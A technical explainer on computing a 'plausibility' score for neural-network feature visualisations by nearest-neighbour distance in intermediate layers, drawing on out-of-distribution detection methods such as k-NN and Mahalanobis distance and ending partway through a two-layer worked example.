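# Scoring the plausibility of feature visualisations by nearest-neighbour distance in a network's intermediate layers

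## What is a feature visualisation, and what does it mean to call one plausible?

A feature visualisation is an image optimised to make a chosen unit of a neural network respond strongly. Researchers make these images to learn what the unit detects. When Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualised the "ladybug" output of four image classifiers, all four produced red-and-black spotted patterns. Many visualisations are much harder to interpret. Some look almost like photographs and others like coloured static, and for a long time people compared methods mostly by eye. The plausibility score is meant to measure part of that difference. It is the distance, inside the network's own layers, between a visualisation and real images of the class it represents.

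### From pixels to logits

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for the colours, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most of this research relies, has 1,000 classes. Between input and output sit the layers. The first layer computes a new set of numbers from the pixels, the second computes another set from the first layer's output, and the last one produces the scores. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, write the whole network as a composition of $L$ functions, one per layer:

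$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$$

Running the network on an image $x$ and stopping after layer $\ell$ gives a vector of activations, $f_\ell(x)$, which is the image's intermediate representation in that layer. This vector can be long. One late layer of CaffeNet, the older classifier that *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses for its examples, gives 4,096 numbers.

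Layers at different depths respond to different features of an image. In MobileNet, a small classifier, Zhu and Cangelosi found units that respond most strongly to edges and fine stripes in the early layers, grids and honeycombs in the middle, and textures resembling fur or eyes nearer the output. So two images can be close in one layer and far apart in another.

The final scores, one per class, are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

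$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

### Activation maximisation

Training a classifier means holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights. Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The procedure usually starts from random noise. At each step it computes how the activation $a$ of the chosen unit would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels a little way in the direction that raises $a$:

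$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Researchers choose the step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the unit responds strongly, and the resulting image is the visualisation. The unit may be a single neuron, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image) or a logit.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to the classes of an ImageNet network, and they did not maximise the class score alone. They subtracted a penalty on the image. Most later methods fit the same general form, here in the notation of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*:

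$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathcal{L}(x) - \lambda \mathcal{R}(x)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the criterion, typically the logit of one class. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is large when the image looks unnatural by some simple test, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much activation to give up for a more natural image. Simonyan and colleagues set $\mathcal{R}$ to the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme intensities.

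Visualisations often maximise the logit instead of the probability because an optimiser can raise the softmax probability $p_c$ by pushing the other classes down, without adding anything of class $c$ to the image. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising probabilities and got less distinct pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported the same in *Feature Visualization*, though they suspected that softmax might simply be harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues prefer probabilities because an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit will probably excite "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and may therefore fail to show what is special about the hartebeest unit. Fel and colleagues scored only logit visualisations for plausibility.

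Without $\mathcal{R}$, the optimisation succeeds but the image is useless. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning rapid variation from one pixel to the next. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and $\mathcal{L}$ does not keep the search there. Many networks also contain operations that skip or merge neighbouring positions. Olah and colleagues show that these operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the optimiser then adds to the image. They acknowledge that this only partly explains the noise. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate alterations that make a classifier err.

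### How the main methods suppress the noise

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods remove genuine edges along with the noise.

Random transformations instead shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small amount before each step. This suppresses noise that depends on exact pixel alignment, because only patterns that survive the changes keep accumulating. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Fel and colleagues include a baseline called CBR, which optimises the pixels directly under ten such transformations and does little else.

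The Fourier method of Olah and colleagues keeps the transformations and changes what the optimiser adjusts. A Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). The method optimises the list $z$ of wave coefficients in place of the pixels, after multiplying it by weights $w$ that boost the low frequencies. Leaving out the transformations, this is

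$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)\big), \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z^* \odot w)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into an image. The criterion stays the same and no image is off limits. What changes is which direction counts as steepest, so that broad structure develops quickly and fine grain slowly. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it to different images.

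The method worked on the networks of its day, but Fel and colleagues argue that in deeper ones the high frequencies eventually appear despite the boost. As evidence, they used a vision transformer (a newer architecture that processes an image as a set of patches) to make ten Fourier visualisations for each ImageNet class, and averaged their spectra. The average spectrum had far more high-frequency energy than that of ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

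Their own method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization or MACO, removes the optimiser's control over the energy at each frequency. Every Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, the strength of its wave, and a phase $\varphi$, the wave's position. MACO sets the magnitudes once, to their average over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of natural images, and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

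Here $\tau$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over such transformations. MACO needs only two kinds, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. The finished visualisation is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$. MACO replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. Fel and colleagues justify this choice with psychophysical work in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

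They also write that the constraint ensures that the images lie in the space of natural images. That claim is too strong, because an image with the same magnitudes but random phases satisfies the constraint and depicts nothing. A natural spectrum rules out only one kind of unnaturalness, and Görgün and colleagues find highly repetitive patterns in both Fourier and MACO visualisations of modern networks.

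To use a learned prior, the researcher first trains a generator $G$, a second network that turns a short code $h$ into a realistic picture, and then searches for a code whose picture $G(h)$ excites the unit. The search can only reach pictures the generator can produce, so these visualisations look the most photographic. But if one shows a well-formed dog, it is unclear whether the classifier learned the shape of dogs or the generator supplied it.

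That worry applies in a weaker form to every regulariser. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising $\mathcal{L} - \lambda\mathcal{R}$ amounts to finding the peak of a distribution in which $\exp(-\lambda\mathcal{R}(x))$ acts as a prior over images. The resulting image then mixes what the unit responds to with what the regulariser favours. MACO also takes an average spectrum from outside the network under study, though this is very little compared with a trained generator.

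Görgün and colleagues change the objective. Their method, VITAL, optimises an image so that its activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. This is close to optimising for plausibility directly, so a good plausibility score for such an image would be weak evidence of anything else.

### Plausibility and three things it is not

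Fel and colleagues call a visualisation plausible if it fits the distribution of real images of its class. A plausible visualisation of a white shark, for example, could pass for one of the real photographs of white sharks. They measure this with a technique borrowed from the detection of unusual inputs, which takes the distance from the visualisation's intermediate representation to the nearest representations of real images. Plausibility has another meaning in explainable AI. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses the word for how well an explanation agrees with expert knowledge, such as how much a heatmap overlaps the true position of a lesion.

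Plausibility in Fel and colleagues' sense is different from strength of activation, though the two are easy to confuse because a unit for sharks should respond to things that look like sharks. Optimisation can produce images that activate a unit more strongly than anything in nature does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an extreme case from a model that predicts brain responses. For a face-selective brain area, the predicted response to an optimised image was about four times the predicted response to a portrait photograph. Fel and colleagues found that images with higher logits tended to be less plausible.

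A visualisation is faithful if it shows what actually drives the unit. A real photograph of the class is as plausible as an image can be, yet it may reveal little about what drives the unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the picture doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A faithful visualisation can also be implausible. If a classifier relies on a spurious cue, the visualisation may have to depart from natural images to expose it, and Fel and colleagues accept that their score would then give it a lower rating. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean strong activation, and use "interpretability" for closeness to natural images.

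People may recognise what a feature visualisation shows even when it looks unrealistic. Many optimised images for "bell pepper" contain several glossy green fragments scattered over the frame. A viewer may well guess the class, although no photograph of a pepper looks like that. Realism is also not enough to make an image informative. Zhou and colleagues, who build their method around closeness to natural images, still write that "interpretability is not equivalent to visual realism", and Fel and colleagues say much the same about their own scores.

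### Why a number was wanted

Before 2023, researchers usually argued for a new visualisation method by showing a row of images. Nguyen and colleagues compared seven methods on the same classes and judged that the generator-based one had the most natural colours and the most realistic global structure, adding that this was "a subjective judgement". Olah and colleagues thought that their Fourier images "seem a lot better" than the alternative, but admitted that fair comparison was hard because each method has its own settings that affect the result. Readers of such a figure can't tell how many classes the researchers tried, or whether a rival method would have done as well with more tuning.

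Psychologists had already tested whether visualisations help people predict a network's behaviour, but those experiments need participants and cover few units. A computed score needs no participants and can cover hundreds of classes. Fel and colleagues describe their three scores, which include plausibility, as the first attempt to evaluate feature visualisation methods systematically, and they warn that no single score is enough. They left out methods with learned priors, since a generator trained on natural images would score well almost by construction. They also restricted the scores to logits. Each logit corresponds to a class, so real photographs are readily available for comparison, which is not the case for a channel in a middle layer.

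## How can distance to the nearest real images reveal an unusual input?

A classifier returns one of its fixed classes for any image, even one that shows none of them, and may give that class a high probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that differ from the training data, so that a person can check them before anyone relies on the predictions. The plausibility score's central measurement comes from this field, where it had a different purpose.

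### The deep nearest-neighbour method

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, started from the assumption that OOD images lie relatively far from the training images in a network's feature space. Their method uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, this layer gives a vector $\phi(x)$ of 2,048 numbers. The method divides the vector by its length,

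$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

so that every image becomes a point on a sphere of radius one. It does this once for each of the $N$ training images and stores the results. For a new image, it computes the distance from $z$ to every stored vector, sorts these distances and keeps the $k$-th smallest, $r_k(z)$. If $r_k(z)$ exceeds a threshold, the image counts as OOD.

The threshold depends only on in-distribution images, so researchers can set it without guessing what the OOD inputs will look like. They typically set it so that 95 per cent of in-distribution images pass, which means that the detector rejects one in twenty of them.

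Dividing each feature vector by its length is essential because in-distribution images tend to produce longer vectors than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in almost the same direction. After the division, every vector has length 1, and the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them, being $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$. A detector that Sun and colleagues built for ImageNet wrongly accepted 38 per cent of OOD images with this step and almost all of them without it.

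Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has roughly one million training images. Averaging the $k$ nearest distances worked about as well as using only the $k$-th. The search covers all classes together, so the method still accepts a picture of a shark if its features are close to those of dog photographs.

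### Why a short distance indicates a dense region

The distance $r_k$ also gives a rough estimate of probability density, meaning how concentrated the training images are around a point. Draw a ball around $z$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour. It contains $k$ of the $N$ stored vectors, so a random image from the same source should fall inside it with a probability of about $k/N$. Density is probability divided by volume, which gives

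$$p(z) \approx \frac{k}{N \, c_d \, r_k(z)^d}$$

Here $p(z)$ is the density at $z$, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions, so $c_d \, r_k(z)^d$ is the volume of the ball around $z$. Unit vectors with $m$ entries lie on the surface of a sphere, so $d = m - 1$ for them.

In two dimensions, "volume" means area and $c_2 = \pi$. Take 1,000 points on a flat sheet and let $k = 10$. If the tenth neighbour is 0.1 away, the disc has an area of 0.031 and contains 1 per cent of the points, so the estimated density is 0.32. If the tenth neighbour is 0.2 away, the disc is four times as large and the estimate falls to 0.08.

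Taking logarithms shows how distance relates to density:

$$\log p(z) \approx \log \frac{k}{N c_d} - d \log r_k(z)$$

The first term is the same for every image, so sorting images by distance gives exactly the reverse of sorting them by estimated density. This requires only that the density is roughly constant inside the ball. The data as a whole can have any shape.

The density estimates themselves mean little in a space with this many dimensions. With $d = 2{,}047$, increasing the distance by only 1 per cent cuts the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million. The error bound that Sun and colleagues cite doesn't help much either, because one of its terms, $(k/N)^{1/d}$, needs to approach zero but is 0.997 with $k = 1{,}000$ and a million images. Image features probably occupy far fewer than 2,047 dimensions, so the estimate may behave better than the bound suggests. Still, the evidence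 for the method is mainly experimental.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding the distance can match the best possible decision rule, given the estimated densities. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of incoming images is OOD, the probability that an image at $z$ is in-distribution is

$$P(\text{in} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\, p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

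where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of the two kinds of image. Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$. The proof assumes that OOD images are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of the training data. A cut-off on $r_k$ then amounts to a cut-off on this probability. The assumption is reasonable if one knows nothing about the OOD inputs, but visualisations come from an optimiser with a known target.

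### The Gaussian alternative

An older approach summarises each class with a formula instead of storing every image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ of every class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. Their score is

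$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the penultimate vector, without scaling to unit length. Apart from the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean, and the maximum picks the closest class. This distance takes the normal spread of the data into account. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 10 in the first counts the same as a deviation of 1 in the second.

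Lee and colleagues motivate the assumption by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as softmax. The reverse doesn't follow, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that aren't Gaussian, and they say only that the features "might" be. However, they show that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the network's own prediction.

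Sun and colleagues tested the features for normality, and every class failed. Features can fail such a test over departures from normality too small to matter, so the comparison of detectors is better evidence. They measured the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, this share averaged 29 per cent for k-NN distance and 38 per cent for Mahalanobis distance across five OOD collections. However, Mahalanobis distance did much better on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs (9 per cent against 28), and much worse on the scene photographs of Places365 (84 against 48).

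The result was clearer on ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 87 per cent of OOD images and k-NN distance 55 per cent, both with the same ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption holds less well with a thousand classes and more complex data. However, k-NN distance did only slightly better there than much simpler scores computed from the logits, such as the energy score, which wrongly accepted 58 per cent.

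The large improvement came from training the network with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, a k-NN distance detector wrongly accepted 38 per cent of OOD images, compared with 63 per cent for a Mahalanobis detector on the same features.

### Detectors that use several layers

Both scores so far use only the penultimate layer. An image can have unusual features that the network has discarded by that point, such as an odd texture or an unnatural pattern of fine detail.

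*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses neighbours to estimate how little support a prediction has in the training data. The method finds an input's nearest neighbours in several layers and counts how many agree with the network's prediction, according to *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025). If the network labels an image "bus" but its neighbours in earlier layers are mostly ostriches, the prediction has little support. The count ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an image far from all the training images could still have $k$ neighbours that all agree. Sun and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of nearest-neighbour distance for out-of-distribution detection, use the distance and ignore the labels.

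Lee and colleagues extended their own score to several layers. They averaged each channel over all positions in the image, fitted the Gaussians separately in each layer $\ell$, and added up the resulting scores with weights $\alpha_\ell$:

$$M_{\text{total}}(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, M_\ell(x)$$

The weights came from a small classifier trained to separate ordinary from abnormal validation images. On a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, using several layers raised the share of OOD images detected from 55 to 91 per cent. For some other OOD collections, a single early layer worked better than the final features.

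Weighting the layers can also make detection worse. Capelli and colleagues tested the method on two networks adapted to CIFAR-100: VGG16, an older convolutional network, and a vision transformer. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random ordinary image receives a more typical score than a random OOD image. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With scene photographs as the OOD data, using several layers raised the AUROC for VGG16 from 0.69 to 0.99. The transformer already reached 0.97 with one layer. When they fitted its layer weights on house numbers and then tested on scenes, the AUROC fell to 0.03, meaning that scenes almost always scored as more typical than ordinary images. Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune their method without any OOD data, which would avoid this mismatch between the data used for fitting and testing.

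Averaging over positions also loses information. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, show that the standard deviation and maximum of each channel also help to separate ordinary from OOD images, and report that adding such statistics improves k-NN detectors. They took the statistics from just before the penultimate layer's averaging step, because ordinary and OOD images overlapped more in earlier layers. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding about early layers, but both results may well be right, since Lee and colleagues measured distance to class means while Hassan, Ngo and colleagues summed channel statistics.

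### Results from 2025 and 2026

Current benchmarks distinguish near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD images, which differ strongly from them. For a CIFAR-10 network, near-OOD data might be photographs of other objects, and far-OOD data might be handwritten digits or close-ups of textures. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, included k-NN and Mahalanobis distance among the baselines for a detector of their own. These are the AUROC values, in per cent:

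| Training data | k-NN, near | k-NN, far | Mahalanobis, near | Mahalanobis, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, full-spectrum | 49.3 | 71.8 | 52.6 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, full-spectrum | 51.8 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 67.0 |

On the CIFAR benchmarks, k-NN distance remains a strong baseline, and near-OOD images are only slightly harder for it than far-OOD ones. On ImageNet, it does no better than guessing for near-OOD images. This is partly because the "full-spectrum" benchmarks deliberately make the task harder by adding corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of the training classes, which a good detector should accept. For example, it should accept a painting of a goldfish but reject a photograph of an unfamiliar fish. k-NN distance can't reliably tell the two apart, which suggests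 that it responds to unusual style as well as unusual content. This is a weakness when detecting new classes but could be useful when measuring realism.

Far-OOD results also vary by dataset. On the 1,000-class benchmark, k-NN distance reached 90 per cent for textures but 68 per cent for photographs of plants and animals. In 2022, Sun and colleagues' detector on an ordinary ResNet-50 also did better on textures, wrongly accepting 11 per cent of them and 78 per cent of Places365 scenes. Like textures, visualisations often consist of repeated patterns, so a k-NN detector would probably flag many of them easily.

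The choice of network may matter more than the choice of score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a vision transformer adapted from a larger training run. They tested NNGuide, a related score that uses neighbours, but not plain k-NN distance. NNGuide was often among the best on the convolutional network, especially for images further from the training data. On the transformer, scores based on gradients or on reconstructing the features did better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that performance depends mainly on the structure of the learned features and less on how sophisticated the score is.

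They attribute the difference to how tightly each class clusters. In some of their convolutional networks, the features of a class gather closely around its mean, and OOD images fall into the gaps between classes. The transformer's classes are more spread out. Still, in the 2022 experiments, k-NN distance beat Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer for all four OOD collections.

"Near" and "far" are loose terms. Canevaro and colleagues count images of house numbers as far from CIFAR-10, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who sort datasets by distance in a separate network's features, place them in the middle.

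### Separating two groups and ranking within one

A detector needs only a threshold between ordinary and OOD images, but a score for visualisations has to rank images that may all lie beyond that threshold. Success at detection is therefore only limited evidence that nearest-neighbour distance can rank visualisations.

The standard metrics don't test ranking among OOD images. AUROC compares each OOD image only with ordinary images, so a detector with a perfect score could still rank visualisations in a random order. Suppose that every photograph has a distance below 0.6, and that five visualisations have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The AUROC is 100 per cent, and it would stay the same if the five distances were shuffled among the visualisations so that the worst image got 0.8 and the best got 1.2.

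The density argument is also weaker far from the data, because it assumes a ball small enough that the density inside is roughly constant. Around an image far from every photograph, the ball has to include a lot of empty space to reach any neighbours, and the formula then gives a positive density where the true density may be zero. In that case the score is only a distance, and two images can be equally far away for unrelated reasons, such as wrong colours in one and wrong shapes in the other.

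The distance also has an upper limit. A ResNet's penultimate features are never negative, so two feature vectors of unit length can be at most 90 degrees apart, a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Every image that shares no active features with the photographs gets this same value, however strange it is.

Some evidence suggests that k-NN distance increases with how unusual an image is. In every row of the table, it separates far-OOD images from ordinary ones better than it separates near-OOD images. Capelli and colleagues came closer to testing whether scores rank images by how unusual they are, applying 13 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-100 images at five intensities. As the corruption became stronger, the detectors' scores generally fell and the corrupted images became easier to tell from clean ones. But k-NN distance wasn't among those detectors, and the test used corrupted photographs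 rather than synthetic images such as feature visualisations.

Visualisations raise a further problem because an optimiser made them. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c^{\top}\phi(x) + b_c$, where $\phi(x)$ is the penultimate-layer vector and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are fixed. Maximising the logit pushes $\phi(x)$ towards the direction of $w_c$. In the most tightly clustered network that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied, $w_c$ almost coincided with the average direction of the real images of class $c$. In such a network, successful optimisation may bring a logit visualisation close to real photographs in the penultimate layer, whether or not it looks anything like them. k-NN distance in that layer alone would therefore be a poor test of its realism.

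Adversarial images are a useful comparison for feature visualisations because an optimiser makes both. Capelli and colleagues tested two attacks, BIM and PGD, that push the network towards a wrong class with high confidence. On VGG16, Mahalanobis distance in one layer near the output reached an AUROC of only 0.42 for BIM and 0.56 for PGD. Combining several layers, with weights fitted on other attacks, raised these to 0.70 and 0.90. On the transformer, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for BIM and from 0.80 to 0.98 for PGD. Several layers helped much less against CW, an attack that changes the prediction by only a narrow margin, and on the transformer the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.57. A visualisation's optimiser keeps raising the logit long after the network predicts the class, so the result is more like the high-confidence attacks than CW. This is a good reason to measure its distance from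 real images in earlier layers as well.

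## How is the plausibility score computed, step by step?

Fel and colleagues adapt the detector of Sun and colleagues to score visualisations. They search for nearest neighbours only among real images of the intended class, and they measure distances in intermediate layers instead of only the penultimate one. Their description is short and leaves out several details that anyone computing the score has to decide.

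### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has made $M$ visualisations with one method, each for the logit of some class. The score for that method takes six steps:

1. Choose the network, normally the one that the visualisations are meant to explain, and a set $S$ of its layers.
2. For each class $c$, collect a reference set $R_c$ of real images. Pass every image $x$ through the network and store its activations $f_\ell(x)$ in each chosen layer $\ell$.
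3. Pass the visualisation $v$ through the same network and record $f_\ell(v)$ in the same layers.
4. In each layer, compute the distance from $f_\ell(v)$ to every stored vector of the class and keep the smallest.
5. Combine the layers' distances into one number for the visualisation.
6. Average this number over all $M$ visualisations.

In symbols, step 4 gives

$$d_\ell(v) = \min_{x \in R_c} \lVert f_\ell(v) - f_\ell(x) \rVert_2$$

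and steps 5 and 6, if the layers are combined by a weighted sum, give

$$D(v) = \sum_{\ell \in S} w_\ell \, d_\ell(v), \qquad P = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} D(v_m)$$

A low $P$ means that the method's visualisations lie close to real images on average. The separate values $D(v_m)$ are worth keeping too, since an average can hide that a method does well on dogs but badly on buildings.

Photographs and visualisations must enter the network in the same form. Classifiers take pixel values in a particular range, and an image in the wrong range will be far from the photographs in every layer, whatever its content. Image size also affects the score. Horama, the library that accompanies MACO, by default makes an image 1,000 pixels wide and feeds the network random crops of it, each resized to 224 pixels. PyPI's *Horama* page gives the scale of these crops as 0.20 to 0.25. If that refers to the length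 of a side, the crops are 200 to 250 pixels wide and enter the network at nearly their original size. Shrinking the whole image to 224 pixels for scoring would then make every pattern in it four to five times smaller than it was during optimisation. Scoring crops avoids this, but a crop may show only part of the object, while the reference photographs usually show all of it.

### What the original description leaves open

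Fel and colleagues search for the single nearest neighbour ($k = 1$) among ImageNet images of the visualisation's class. They score 500 visualisations, each maximising one class logit. They do not state in the text which layers they used, whether they scaled the features, how many reference images they had or how they combined the layers.

"Intermediate layer" can mean several things. In a vision transformer, each block has an output, but it also computes internal vectors called queries, keys and values, which it uses to determine how much each patch of the image influences the others. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) tried all of these in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, which uses nearest neighbours to find unknown objects in road scenes. The internal vectors outperformed the block outputs by about 20 per cent in one transformer and about 55 per cent in another. Two researchers could therefore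 both report using the last block of the same network and still measure different things.

Fel and colleagues cite the detector of Sun and colleagues but don't say whether they kept its scaling to unit length.

Adding a reference image to $R_c$ can only shorten the distance to the nearest one or leave it unchanged. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class and usually more than a thousand training photographs, so the same visualisation can get noticeably different scores from the two sets.

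Summing the distances from each layer ranks visualisations the same way as averaging them, as long as the layers stay the same. Another option is to join the vectors from all layers into one long vector and search once. To score well, the visualisation must then resemble a single photograph in every layer. With a separate search in each layer, it could match the colours of one shark photograph and the outline of another, even if no real image combines the two.

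### What the published numbers can tell us

Fel and colleagues report a MACO score of 1,473 for one transformer. The most natural reading of a detector based on unit-length vectors is that it averages the distances between them, but that average can't exceed 2 because two such vectors are never more than 2 apart. Summing the distances over layers wouldn't explain the score either, because reaching 1,473 would take at least 737 layers.

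The score of 1,473 could still come from unit-length vectors if it is a total over the 500 visualisations instead of a mean. Each visualisation would then contribute about 2.95 on average, which is possible if distances are summed over two layers.

Unscaled features seem the simpler explanation. If two unscaled vectors differ by a typical amount $\delta$ in each of $p$ entries, they are $\delta\sqrt{p}$ apart, so the distance grows with the number of entries. With 2,048 entries, a distance of 1,473 requires a typical difference of 33 per entry. With 100,000 entries, about the output size of a ResNet-50's last block before any averaging, a difference of 4.7 is enough. This makes long, unscaled vectors plausible, but the published numbers alone aren't enough to confirm it.

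### What the released code contains

Fel and colleagues point readers to Xplique, a toolbox for explaining neural networks, for the Fourier and CBR implementations they used. DEEL's API documentation describes the toolbox's metrics as being for attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to a prediction. One metric removes the most important pixels and records how far the class probability falls. None of the documented metrics measures the distance between a visualisation and real images.

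Horama's documentation doesn't describe a scoring function either. Its three main functions all make images. One implements MACO, one implements a Fourier method, and the third, accentuation, starts from an image the user supplies. The public documentation therefore doesn't fill the four gaps.

Horama's default settings also differ from those of the original comparison. Fel and colleagues ran 256 optimisation steps and made images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the library defaults to 1,000 steps and 1,000 pixels. Version 0.3.0 has a "penalty" setting, 1.0 by default, which is missing from the earlier description on Serre Lab's *Horama* page and unexplained in the documentation. Anyone who scores images made with Horama should report the version and settings with the result.

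The functions return an image and a transparency map. The map comes from gradients averaged over the whole optimisation, and it fades out the areas that mattered little to the unit. Whoever computes the score has to decide whether to apply the map first. Applying it puts the visualisation against a plain background, which few photographs have, but if it is left out, the score also counts regions that a reader of the finished figure would hardly notice.

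In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) uses the same kind of distance for a different purpose. He breaks a network's activations down into a small set of recurring patterns, rebuilds the activations from those patterns and measures how far each rebuilt vector lies from the closest original one. He uses the penultimate layer and 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. That is more than ten times the number of photographs ImageNet has per class, so the set presumably includes many crops of each photograph. It would be risky to assume the same settings for the MACO scores, because the earlier description refers to "intermediate layers" and the thesis uses only one layer.

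### A worked example with two layers

Unscaled distances cause trouble as soon as there is more than one layer, because layers differ in the size of their activations. Take a network with two chosen layers, each of which gives only two numbers, and a reference set of three photographs:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Photograph 2 | (12, 2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
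| Photograph 3 | (9, 3) | (0.9, −0.1) |
| Visualisation | (20, 10) | (0, 1) |
| Distance to the nearest photograph | 11.31 | 1.13 |

In layer A, the visualisation is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.14$ from photograph 1, $\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2} = 11.31$ from photograph 2 and $\sqrt{11^2 + 7^2} = 13.04$ from photograph 3. The same calculation in layer B gives 1.41, 1.13 and 1.42. Only the smallest distance in each layer counts. These add up to $11.31 + 1.13 = 12.44$, 91 per cent of which comes from layer A.

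This share mostly reflects the size of the numbers in layer A. To see how unusual the visualisation is, compare its distance with the distances between the photographs themselves. In layer A, the nearest other photograph is 2.83 away for photographs 1 and 2 and 3.16 away for photograph 3, which gives a mean of 2.94. In layer B, the three values are 0.141, 0.283 and 0.141, with a mean of 0.189. Dividing by these means gives

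$$\frac{11.31}{2.94} = 3.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1.13}{0.189} = 6.0$$

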